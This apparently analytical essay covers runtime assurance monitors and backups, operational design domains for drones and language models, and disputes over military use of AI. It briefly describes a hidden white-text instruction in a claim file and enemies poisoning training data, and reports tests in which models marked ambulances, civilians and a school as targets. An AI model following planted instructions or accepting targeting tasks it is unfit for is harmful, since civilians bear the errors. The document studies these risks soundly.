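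Let S be the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong, such as a car that hasn't hit anything. R is a smaller set within S, made up of the states from which the backup can keep the system in S. At each check, the rule is:

Use the complex controller if every state it could reach before the next check is in R. Otherwise, use the backup.

The developer then has to verify the monitor, switch and backup, and the sensors they use, but not everything the complex controller might do. This is a great advantage when the complex controller is a neural network.

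The idea predates today's learned controllers. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. In his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which backs up its newer flight controller with one based on the older 747. The standards body ASTM International later turned the idea into a standard practice for aircraft, F3269. The 2017 edition covered drones with complex functions, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft systems in general.

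### Why the switch has to happen early

In this invented example, an automated truck drives at 72 km/h (20 m/s) towards a fallen tree. The monitor and switch together take 0.5 s to transfer control to the backup, which then brakes at 5 m/s². The distance sensor can be wrong by up to 5 m.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Travel before the backup takes over | 20 × 0.5 | 10 |
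| Braking | 20² / (2 × 5) | 40 |
| Sensor error | | 5 |
| **Latest safe switching distance** | | **55** |

If the monitor waits until the tree is 30 m away, the truck, moving at 20 m/s, travels 10 m before the backup takes over and has only 20 m left for braking. Even if the backup works perfectly and brakes at 5 m/s², the truck hits the tree at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 20), or about 14 m/s (51 km/h). At 30 m the truck is still in S, because it has not hit anything, but it has already left R, the set of states from which the backup can prevent a collision.

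The calculation also assumes that the complex controller holds the truck at a steady speed until the switch. If the controller could accelerate the truck at 2 m/s² during that half second, the truck would need about 59 m. A monitor for an unverified controller has to allow for the worst thing the controller could do in that time.

The backup also has limits. On a wet road where it can brake at only 2.5 m/s², the switching distance at a steady 20 m/s rises from 55 m to 95 m. If the monitor classifies the wet road as dry, it will switch too late. Runtime assurance therefore reduces the problem of defining a domain, but the developer still needs to know in which conditions the backup works.

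Switching much earlier than necessary also causes problems. If the backup braked for every object within 200 m, the truck could hardly drive in traffic, and its users would soon want to turn the backup off.

The US Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems recommends runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test. According to the guidebook, this lets testers try riskier behaviour without risking a catastrophic failure. The same wrapper can work with different algorithms that fit its interface, and it can counter corrupted code. The drawbacks listed include extra computing, more complexity and the need to verify the wrapper itself. The guidebook also calls finding the safety boundary and checking it in real time a significant challenge. The 55 m above depends on speed, braking and sensor error, and the boundary for an aircraft near mountains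 has many more dimensions.

The guidebook also suggests that the monitor might use machine learning to detect anomalies and that its response might be a complex recovery manoeuvre. Both could be useful, but they fit poorly with the rest of the advice because the safety argument depends on the monitor and backup being simpler than the controller they supervise. A learned anomaly detector can give extra warnings without weakening that argument, as long as the verified limits still apply when the detector misses something.

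### Evidence from military aircraft

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system applies the same principle to a human pilot. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in an automatic recovery and compares it with a map of the terrain. When the recovery path gets too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot.

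The US Air Force began fielding the system in 2014 and by the early 2020s credited it with saving about a dozen pilots. Some had lost consciousness during hard turns and could not have recovered the aircraft themselves. These cases are strong evidence that the recovery works, but the number of saves doesn't measure how often the system intervened unnecessarily or failed to intervene.

The designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, to not impede the pilot and to avoid collisions. This order explains why the system waits until nearly the last moment to act. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that kept interrupting them would be of little use.

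Testers used a similar arrangement for learned controllers on the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. DARPA and the Air Force made 21 test flights with it between December 2022 and September 2023, including practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within about 2,000 ft of each other. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

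Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme. By the usual rule, the count of clean trials restarts after each substantial change, and even 21 clean flights with a single version would show only that the takeover rate was probably below about 13% per flight. The flights are therefore weak evidence about the reliability of any one controller, but better evidence that a team can flight-test software that keeps changing when safety doesn't depend on that software alone. However, safety pilots are not the simple, verified backup that the Simplex architecture uses, and an expendable drone has no room for them.

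### When a weapon can't keep within its limits

A backup controller that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground can't determine whether an attack should go ahead. For that decision, Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that can't stay within its intended limits to end the engagement or seek input from its operator. The directive's ethical principles also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

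Jamming can prevent the weapon from asking an operator for input by cutting its radio link. If the weapon also can't stay within its limits, it must end the engagement. The Department of Defense rule doesn't specify what the weapon should do next, which is a problem for a drone carrying a warhead because it can't simply park as a car can.

| Response | Purpose | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Abort and come down | Prevents an attack in changed circumstances | An enemy recovers the drone, or a civilian finds the live warhead |
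| Loiter | Allows time for the link to return | The drone burns fuel while the scene below changes |
| Return | Saves the drone | It leads the enemy to the launch site or brings a live warhead over friendly troops |
| Self-destruct | Keeps the technology from the enemy | Debris injures people below |
| Continue | Completes the mission despite jamming | The drone kills people who arrived after the operator's last look |

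Designers can combine these responses, but the drone has to choose in time. Suppose it has fuel for 30 minutes, needs 12 to get home and keeps 3 in reserve. It can loiter for 15 minutes, after which it can't get home with its reserve intact. The same reasoning determines when the drone must stop loitering and when the truck must brake.

A predictable response also gives the enemy something to exploit. If drones always return when they lose their link, a jammer protects whatever is beside it, and if they always self-destruct, the jammer becomes a cheap air-defence weapon. A drone that returns by satellite navigation may follow a false signal to the wrong place. Armed forces most want drones to continue their mission, because jamming the link then has no effect, but this option puts bystanders at the greatest risk.

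Losing its link does not by itself mean that a weapon must stop. Many missiles have no link after launch and can still hit a target that an operator selected, within the intended time and area. But the operator's decision becomes less reliable with time. Suppose there is a 2% chance each minute that civilians come close to the target. The chance that they have arrived is about 10% after five minutes and about 45% after half an hour. A time limit measured from the operator's last look would therefore be more useful than a general permission to continue.

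The Pentagon exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons. A drone that normally waits for an operator to choose its targets, but selects its own when the enemy jams it, has such a mode, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption even if its makers call the mode a fallback.

### Can a commander accept the risk?

People disagree about whether a military system may ever keep operating outside its domain. Those who would allow it argue that mission need can justify it if a commander knowingly accepts the risk. Written limits often reflect how much testing the budget allowed rather than where the system will fail, and stopping can also lead to deaths.

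Suppose an unarmed supply truck reaches mud deeper than anything in its tests. If it stops, two soldiers must guard it overnight, each with a 5% chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 0.1. If it continues, it may roll over and kill one person. Continuing is therefore better if the chance of a fatal rollover is below 10%. The commander doesn't need an exact figure, only good reason to believe the chance is well below 10%, which experience with crewed trucks in similar mud might provide.

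Supporters can also point to existing practice. The directive refers developers to Military Standard 882E, under which officials formally accept risks that engineers can't remove. Only more senior officials can accept the more serious risks.

Opponents reply that accepting a risk requires some idea of its size, which the tests don't provide outside the domain. On this view, a commander who overrides the limit is guessing, and signing for the risk is no substitute for a safety case. The existing safety case and the legal review of the weapon were both done for specified conditions. Exceptions can also become routine, especially if the first few turn out well. Ten successful trips through deep mud would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 26%.

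The opponents are right that the original safety case no longer covers the system, but that alone doesn't make every use outside the domain illegal. Under the law of armed conflict, the legality of an attack depends on factors such as its target, the expected harm to civilians and the precautions the commander took. Outside the tested domain, the commander has much less evidence that the weapon will hit only what they intend, so those precautions are harder to defend.

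The two sides are partly arguing about different cases. With the truck, the commander can compare dangers to soldiers under the same command, and may have evidence from other vehicles. With a weapon that has to recognise its target, much of the danger falls on civilians who have not agreed to it, and experience with other weapons is little help in predicting how this model will handle an unfamiliar scene. The argument for letting a commander accept the risk is therefore reasonable for the truck but weak for the weapon.

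Under US policy, anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. A commander can't widen the approved limits by accepting more risk. When the link to the weapon works, the operator can tell it to continue after it reports a problem, but only within those rules.

When the link to a drone may fail, the commander has to decide before launch what the drone will do without it. An order might allow the drone to continue for two minutes after losing contact, against a target the operator has already selected. If testers have tried two-minute losses and reviewers have approved them, the drone is still inside its domain during that time. If they haven't, nobody has evidence that the drone can carry out the order, and it can't request new instructions after losing contact.

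## General-purpose models that have no declared domain

A drone that may lose its link has one job, so an order to it can name a target, a place and a number of minutes. A large language model, by contrast, learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and companies sell it for many jobs, such as drafting letters, writing software, translating and answering questions. Many such models also accept images. Weyns and Andersson's reasoning implies that these models have a domain, as all software does, but their makers haven't declared one.

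### Why the usual method breaks down

The runway team could describe a landing approach with six numbers and calculate from them where the runway would appear in the picture, but no such small set of numbers describes a text. A program can measure an email's length and identify its language, but adding "not" can reverse the email's meaning while barely changing its length and leaving its language the same.

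The user also chooses the task, which makes it hard for the maker to calculate an expected failure rate. The maker can't know in advance how often the model will be used in each condition, and what counts as a failure depends on the task. For example, a missing date can ruin a contract summary but does no harm to a birthday poem.

Makers of general-purpose models publish usage policies and test results instead of a declared domain. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon, for example, rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This works like a permissive definition, in which anything the developer does not rule out is inside the domain. But the exclusions cover purposes rather than operating conditions,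 so a unit that wants to translate radio intercepts can infer that OpenAI permits this, but not which dialects the model handles well.

A test score averages over tasks that the test's designers chose, in proportions that probably don't match any customer's work. Customers also seldom know what the training data contained, so they usually have no baseline for an out-of-distribution detector.

### Khlaaf's proposal

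Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical systems then at the security firm Trail of Bits, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that nobody can assess the risk of a general model without a defined operating envelope, because such a model has too many possible applications. She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She proposes extending the operational design domain from automated driving to AI-based systems in general, with a new taxonomy.

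| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Application | Health, law, finance, defence |
| Users and agents | End users, people described in the data, human reviewers |
| Vector (where a hazard enters or spreads) | Sensors, training data, the model, its interface |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, religion |
| Assets | Data, computing power, money, staff |

A model needs a separate assessment for each of its applications. Assessors go through every category and record the hazards that could arise, including those from interactions between categories. They rate each hazard by probability and severity, add safeguards and rate it again.

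Khlaaf also separates safety from "alignment", the aim of making a model's behaviour match human intentions. A system can do exactly what its designers intended and still cause harm. For example, a summariser told to write three sentences may obey by leaving out a mention of a school.

The proposal gives assessors a routine for general-purpose models, which they lacked before, but its entries are much less exact than "rainfall below 2.5 mm an hour". "Health" has no range, and a runtime monitor can't easily tell when a conversation has moved into it. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for finding hazards than for setting a boundary. The search is also large, because Khlaaf's lists contain eight kinds of users and agents, six vectors, 19 protected characteristics and seven assets, which multiply to 6,384 combinations for a single application. She leaves the likelihood of each harm to later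 research, so many of the ratings would depend on judgement.

### Commercial models in intelligence and targeting

Khlaaf's later paper with Myers West and Whittaker, *Mind the Gap* (2024), examines commercial models that armed forces adapt, focusing on intelligence, surveillance and the search for targets. Military systems normally need traceability, a record of everything that went into them. Commercial models learn from web pages that anyone can edit and from the feedback of workers the customer can't identify, so an enemy could plant misleading examples long before an army buys the model. The paper also describes a contractor that advertised targeting reports generated automatically from open sources, which are notorious for misinformation.

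The paper suggests considering separate models for military use. This would help with traceability, but the paper concedes that military-only models would be inaccurate in the same ways. They would also still need a domain.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue against using general benchmarks as evidence that a model is fit for military tasks. They point out that a safety case covers a specific application in a defined environment. They reproduce a standard scale of safety integrity levels, on which a protective function may fail on 1% to 10% of demands at the lowest level and on 0.001% to 0.01% at the highest. By the rule of three, about 30 trials without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below 10%, and about 30,000 would support a claim that it is below 0.01%. Puzzles from a general benchmark don't count towards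 either total, because they aren't drawn from the application.

The paper's claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data is too strong. General-purpose models often handle requests that nobody prepared them for. The argument still holds with the weaker claim that nobody can predict which unfamiliar requests a model will get right.

### A domain for each application

The usual reply is that a general model doesn't need a domain as long as each application built on it has one. Khlaaf's own proposal suggests the same, as does work from the Pentagon's AI office. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) limits its central safety claim to a system "operating within its defined scope". It requires developers to document the environment, the expected use and foreseeable misuse, and to reassess the system after major changes.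 On the civilian side, Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* applies the operational design domain to systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk.

A hypothetical insurer uses an assistant built on a commercial language model to summarise motor claims. The assistant's operational design domain covers typed English files of up to 40 pages, made up of four types of document, for a claims handler who has the file open and decides what to pay. A small program checks the language, length and document types before the model receives a file, and sends any file outside these limits to a person. Staff can press a "summarise" button but can't type their own requests.

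The button matters most because it fixes the task, which lets the insurer define a failure as a summary that omits or misstates any of ten listed facts, such as who was driving. If the model summarizes 300 randomly chosen closed files without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1%. The insurer has to repeat the test whenever the supplier replaces the model.

The reply works here, but locking the task removes much of the flexibility that makes people buy a general model. Some gaps also remain, such as a claimant hiding an instruction to the model in white text on a white page.

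### From the insurer to an intelligence cell

A military intelligence cell now adopts the same assistant to summarise reports about one district. The model and the button stay the same.

| What changes | Insurer | Intelligence cell | What a monitor could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Typed English | Arabic dialects, slang, code words, machine transcripts | The language, often the dialect, but rarely a code word |
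| Sources | Customers, garages, police | Intercepts, social media, captured papers | The type of source, but not always the real author |
| Deliberate falsehoods | Some fraudulent claims | Planned deception by an organisation | Contradictions, but not a consistent lie |
| Time pressure | A working day | Ten minutes | The deadline, and whether anyone opened the originals |
| Cost of error | A wrong payment that the insurer can correct | An attack on the wrong building | Almost nothing, because the text is the same |

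**Language.** The insurer's assistant starts with typed text, but the cell's may start with a recording. Suppose software transcribes the key fact correctly 95% of the time, translates it correctly 90% of the time and summarises it correctly 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the fact survives all three steps about 83% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97). The summariser is as accurate as it was at the insurer, but the share of wrong results has risen from 3% to about 17%. Khlaaf and Myers West warn about errors accumulating in this way, and cite evidence of poor performance in Arabic and of faulty machine translation of intercepts in Gaza, but they don't give error rates.

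**Deception.** A monitor might compare sources and raise an alarm when they disagree. Suppose each of five posts has a 30% chance of being false. If five people wrote them independently, the chance that all five are false is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If one enemy officer wrote all five, that chance is 30%. The posts agree in both cases, so the monitor would raise no alarm, and the agreement might make the analyst more confident in a lie.

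The harm that an error in a summary could cause depends on how the summary is used. The same text may help a patrol choose a road and later help a commander choose a target. Limits on use therefore belong in the concept of employment, for instance as a rule that no summary may be the only basis for an attack.

The cell could still declare a useful domain, such as standard Arabic documents from two named sources, with the originals attached and the output used only for background reading. Software could enforce most of these limits, but the domain would be far narrower than the cell wanted. It would also be harder to test, because the cell may never learn which intercepts were true, while the insurer's closed files usually show what happened. The reply therefore holds for the insurer but only partly for the cell, whose most dangerous condition neither the model nor a monitor can reliably detect.

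### Evidence from target marking

Measurements of general models on military tasks are scarce compared with claims about them. In November 2026, Vals AI, a US evaluation firm, produced one of the few with published numbers. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes two tests in which researchers gave models images and asked them to mark military targets.

The first test used computer-generated battlefield scenes viewed from three kinds of drone. Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, marked at least one target in 73% and 71% of responses to plain requests. Three models from other companies did so in 78% or 79%. These figures measure willingness, not accuracy, since a model that drew boxes at random would score 100%. Opus 5.5 wrongly marked ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians, and several models wrongly marked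 surrendering soldiers.

The second test used real satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of responses, twice the rate of any other company's model. OpenAI's three models never marked it, but that doesn't prove they recognised it as a school, because a model that declines the task also marks nothing. Missiles reportedly fired by US forces hit this school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, mostly schoolchildren, but the test is not evidence that AI played any part in that strike.

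Results from photographs of one site and a set of artificial scenes show that a model can accept a task it isn't fit for, but they can't establish an error rate for satellite images in general. Anthropic's rules of 8 October bar customers from using Claude to build targeting software, yet the researchers encountered no automated filter that blocked a response, so the written exclusion was not backed by monitoring. Anthropic called the outcomes "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards.

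The tests also show how much results can change between versions of a model. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of satellite responses, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. An application's domain must therefore name the model version, or the evidence may describe a version that is no longer in use.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

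In February 2026, Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, disagreed publicly about which uses a general model is fit for. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the department already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He refused to let the department use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and engage targets without any human involvement.

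Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted to use the models "for any lawful purpose". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, responded on social media by calling Amodei a liar who wanted to control the military personally. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a fuller argument that he gave on CNBC in November. He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the department's suppliers include weapons developers, who can't depend on a product they aren't allowed to use for their work.

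Accounts of the limits differ, partly because the limits changed. A few days before Amodei's statement, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also banned "lethal" and "kinetic" uses. Anthropic later told a court it had agreed to drop all the limits except the two prohibitions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The wider list Michael gave in November may refer to the October rules.

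The dispute contains two arguments that need separate answers, one of which is about reliability. Amodei wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. Testers could check this for a particular weapon in particular conditions, but he didn't specify any conditions or failure rates. The argument would no longer hold if the models improved enough. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said the department had turned down an offer of joint research on reliability. Michael doesn't dispute the reliability claim in his quoted replies. The Vals AI results support it for finding targets in images, although no model in those tests was connected to a weapon.

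The other argument is about who sets the limits. The Pentagon holds that a buyer must be free to use a technology for any lawful purpose and that a private vendor may not dictate what the military does with it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions, but said Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that endangers soldiers and civilians. The two arguments are separate, because the models could be too unreliable for weapons even if the decision belongs entirely to the Pentagon.

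In the earlier notation, a weapon may operate only in D ∩ R ∩ M, the conditions that the developer's evidence supports and that the reviewers and the commander both allow. A contract for "any lawful use" removes the supplier's veto but doesn't expand D, because a system can fail at a legal use. Anthropic's ban on surveillance doesn't define D either, since Amodei objects to mass surveillance partly because AI would make it so effective.

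The Pentagon's strongest point is that a model with built-in restrictions might refuse a task during an operation, which would be a failure for the unit relying on it. A supplier could reduce this risk by declaring, as part of the model's domain, what it will refuse and letting testers confirm the list before the model is fielded.

### The courts and the other supplier

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. His department relied on two laws, and the resulting cases had different outcomes.

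In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one supply-risk designation of Anthropic on 27 August as "illegal and baseless". MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports her finding that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that Anthropic had no back door into models deployed in national security systems, and added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

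In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered necessary. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under that law. Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough to use in a weapon.

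On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had stretched a law against hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor (summarised in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

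OpenAI's exclusions complicate the argument about authority. They largely overlap with Anthropic's two, and OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts include them. If so, the Pentagon accepts some limits from a supplier, and the wording or means of enforcement must matter more to it than the principle. However, only OpenAI's description of the terms is public.

Both companies' bans also leave a large gap. Just Security points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and that AI agents which propose plans to commanders don't fit clearly into the Pentagon's categories. Under Amodei's February definition, a model that marks buildings for a human to approve isn't a fully autonomous weapon. But an officer who has to review 80 marked buildings in an hour has 45 seconds for each, and may approve a school that the model marked by mistake.

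### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's plans suggest that such arrangements will become more common. The targeting doctrine it approved in April is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018, according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes AI starting an action while humans monitor it, and contrasts this with the current practice, in which a human initiates each action. The doctrine adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

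The doctrine also warns forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It says that AI-assisted decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. The White House's June memorandum, which ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, came two months later.

Asked about the report, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about future practice. But the statement doesn't specify which decisions count as critical. If marking a building isn't one of them, a human first exercises judgement only after the model has narrowed the choice.

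Under the doctrine, AI is supposed to corroborate information by comparing target data from several platforms. This is a good way to catch a faulty sensor, but it works poorly on five posts by the same enemy officer, because they all come from one source. Some targeting experts hope for a simpler safeguard that would automatically compare target data with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. For a school beside a naval base, this would work only if the map was up to date and the reviewer had time to look.
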